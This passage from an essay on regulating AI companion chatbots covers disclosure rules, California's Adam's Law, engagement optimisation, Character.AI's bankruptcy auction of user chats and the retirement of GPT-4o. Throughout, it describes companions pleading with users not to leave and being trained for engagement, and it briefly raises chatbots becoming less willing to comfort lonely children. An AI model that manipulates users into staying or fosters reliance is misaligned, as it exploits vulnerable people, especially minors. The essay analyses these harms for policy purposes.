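The disclosure rules mostly require apps to tell people what they already know. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so an app sold openly as an AI companion may not need one. The EU's rule has a comparable exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI. New York requires the notice for everyone, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

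Most conversations also end before the three-hour notice repeats. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes every night would spend almost six hours a week with it and never see a repeat notice.

Companies don't have to disclose in these notices whether a system chooses its replies to keep users talking. Legislators have so far required only plain labels, not the fuller disclosure that weakened a chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

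### Limits on time and access

Adam's Law sets limits that do not depend on a child's willpower. By default, a child can use a companion for no more than one hour per session and two hours per day. Push notifications are off, and so is memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Judging by the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, turning off memory may do little to weaken attachment, but turning off notifications prevents the companion from using them to draw a child back.

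The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls. A child who uses apps from three companies could therefore talk for six hours a day without exceeding any limit.

Age limits are useful only if companies know how old their users are. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that phones and app stores will pass a user's age bracket to the app. For browser users, California's proposed regulations would let companies determine age from facial analysis or identity documents, but not from the user's own word. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation.

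A company that doesn't check ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, which could limit some adults to one-hour sessions. A company that excludes children has to do little more than check ages and publish how it does so. Many companies may find it cheaper to exclude children than to redesign their characters, and the characters in the adult version could then keep pleading with users.

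Adam's Law may leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's three-hour reminders and other duties towards known minors. Its own rules on time limits and manipulation don't start until 1 July, but the section that deletes the old duties has no such delay.

### Rules about what companies gain

Neither SB 243 nor New York's law restricts what a company may train its models to maximise. Adam's Law indirectly affects the incentive to keep children chatting. A company may not use what a child says about themselves in a chat to target advertising at them, or sell the personal information it gathers. It may still show advertisements based on the child's age, rough location and any interest in products they mention during the session. Each hour of a child's attention will therefore be worth less to the company, but the company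 will still earn more when the child chats for longer.

Hiniker and colleagues would go further and prohibit optimising for engagement altogether. They would also let companies design for attachment only when it serves a specific, clearly stated goal of the user's. Such a rule has an advantage over a list of forbidden phrases, because if regulators ban one plea while the reward stays the same, training can produce another that works as well.

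A ban on engagement training would not remove pleas that a model had picked up from novels, and regulators would need access to a company's training records to enforce it. They would also have to decide what counts as engagement. Rewarding long conversations clearly counts, but a company that rewards users' ratings may produce much the same behaviour, since people at first rate relationship-seeking models more highly. The ban would work better combined with rules on what companions say, because it would reduce the pressure to find substitutes for whatever those rules prohibit.

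### What companies changed

Character.AI made the largest change before any law required it. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the change in late October, about four weeks before it took effect, and in the meantime limited teenagers to two hours a day, then to less. In 2026 it began monitoring conversations more closely and added mental health resources for users who mention self-harm.

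Those protections now depend on a bankruptcy court. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It proposed to auction its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The chats include conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the chats are linked to users' profiles and, for users the company had flagged, to risk scores.

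A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale in late November, arguing that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed buyer was a company registered one day before Character.AI selected it as the initial bidder, and that the court papers did not name its financial backer.

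On 2 December the company announced that the same buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer, which meets one of the coalition's demands. Adults' accounts, characters and chats will pass to the buyer so that they can continue without interruption. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has not yet approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

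The new owner has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but that promise is voluntary, whereas Adam's Law will bind whoever runs the app in California. Character.AI also faced heavy legal pressure, so the bankruptcy does not show that protecting minors ruins a company. In January, for example, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its founders, alleging unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices.

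OpenAI's main difficulty came from withdrawing a product. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT almost overnight. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

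De Freitas says designers should remove features such as abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to users in crisis. None of the American companion laws described here requires companies to give notice before they change or withdraw a companion, although users' grief is clearer evidence of the harm this causes than of any other harm.

### How long the rules took

Character.AI gives a rough measure of how quickly legislators respond.

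| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public | 0 |
| February 2024 | A fourteen-year-old user dies by suicide; his mother later sues | 17 |
| November 2025 | New York's law takes effect | 38 |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | 40 |
| July 2026 | China's rules take effect | 46 |
| July 2027 | Adam's Law begins to restrict manipulation of children | 58 |

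New York's rule came 21 months after the death, faster than any genetic defence could evolve in birds but slower than companies can change their products. The delay also depends on what counts as a defence. The earliest American rules required notices and suicide protocols, while California's first rule against discouraging a child from leaving will come almost five years after the launch.

Regulators can apply older laws much sooner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children, and in 2025 fined the company €5 million. It used the EU's general privacy law, adopted in 2016, before Replika existed. The attorneys general likewise relied partly on existing consumer protection law, and Character.AI announced the exclusion of minors' data less than two weeks after they objected. These laws were old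 defences that worked against a new threat, as egg rejection did for Hispaniola's weavers.

An old law addresses only the harm it was written for. Privacy law can stop a company from collecting what a child confides, but it does little to stop a character from begging the child to stay.

### Whether the measures work

There is more evidence that companies can change what their models say than that these changes help users. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had led to about 80% fewer replies that broke the company's rules on emotional reliance. The figure does not show whether people became less dependent on the model.

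The new laws are too recent to evaluate properly, and some of the data they will produce may not help much. From July 2027, companies must report to California how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean more users were in danger or the software had become better at detecting them. Adam's Law should produce more useful evidence because it requires independent audits, and the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

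Researchers could also repeat the farewell audit before and after July 2027, using accounts registered to children and to adults. If manipulative replies became rarer only in the children's accounts, the law would be the likely cause. If companions stopped pleading that they needed the user but began using curiosity to keep the user from leaving, companies would have followed the wording of the law while continuing what it was meant to stop.

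The best evidence for limiting exposure comes from the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, but the trial's software blocked more than thirty assistants at once. A law that binds one company, or a company that restricts only its own app, leaves other apps available, and hundreds of companion apps were earning revenue in 2025. When Soulmate closed in 2023, some of its users recreated their companions on other apps. Teenagers whom Character.AI turned away could do the same, possibly on apps with weaker safeguards. General assistants can also play a companion on request.

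This is a reason to write rules for a whole market, as California did when it defined companion chatbots by what they can do. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law cannot stop someone from running a freely downloadable model on their own computer, but that takes more effort than opening an app, and many people will not bother.

### The comfort that restrictions take away

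Restrictions can deprive lonely people of something that helps them. The therapist interviewed by TechRadar said that being heard and accepted can be meaningful even when it comes from a machine, which fits the short-lived relief found in experiments. A teenager who uses a companion character as a substitute for an unkind parent would still lack a kind parent if a law took the character away.

This objection has already shaped California's laws. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). Almost any language model might do one of these things under some conditions. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use. Adam's Law instead lists behaviours to prevent and lets children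 keep using chatbots. OpenAI supported it, and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes it as more broadly supported than the social media law Newsom signed the same day.

De Freitas replies to the objection by distinguishing manipulation from companionship. He suggests that regulators ask whether each feature engages the user's wish for comfort or their wish to give care, and whether it supports them or keeps them from leaving. A companion could still listen, remember and be available at three in the morning, but it would have to say goodbye when the user does.

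The reply is convincing for farewells. Someone who has decided to leave has usually had the comfort they came for, and they can return at any time. Flourish already manages without pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye. A rule on farewells could also protect adults without limiting how long they talk or what they talk about.

Other measures make this separation less cleanly. A companion barred from claiming any emotion might seem colder, and some users may benefit from feeling that it needs them. Adam's Law also forbids a chatbot to encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support. That is a sensible precaution for a child who has other people to turn to, but a cautious company might respond by making its chatbot less willing to comfort a child who has no one else. Time limits end kind and manipulative conversations after the same amount of time.
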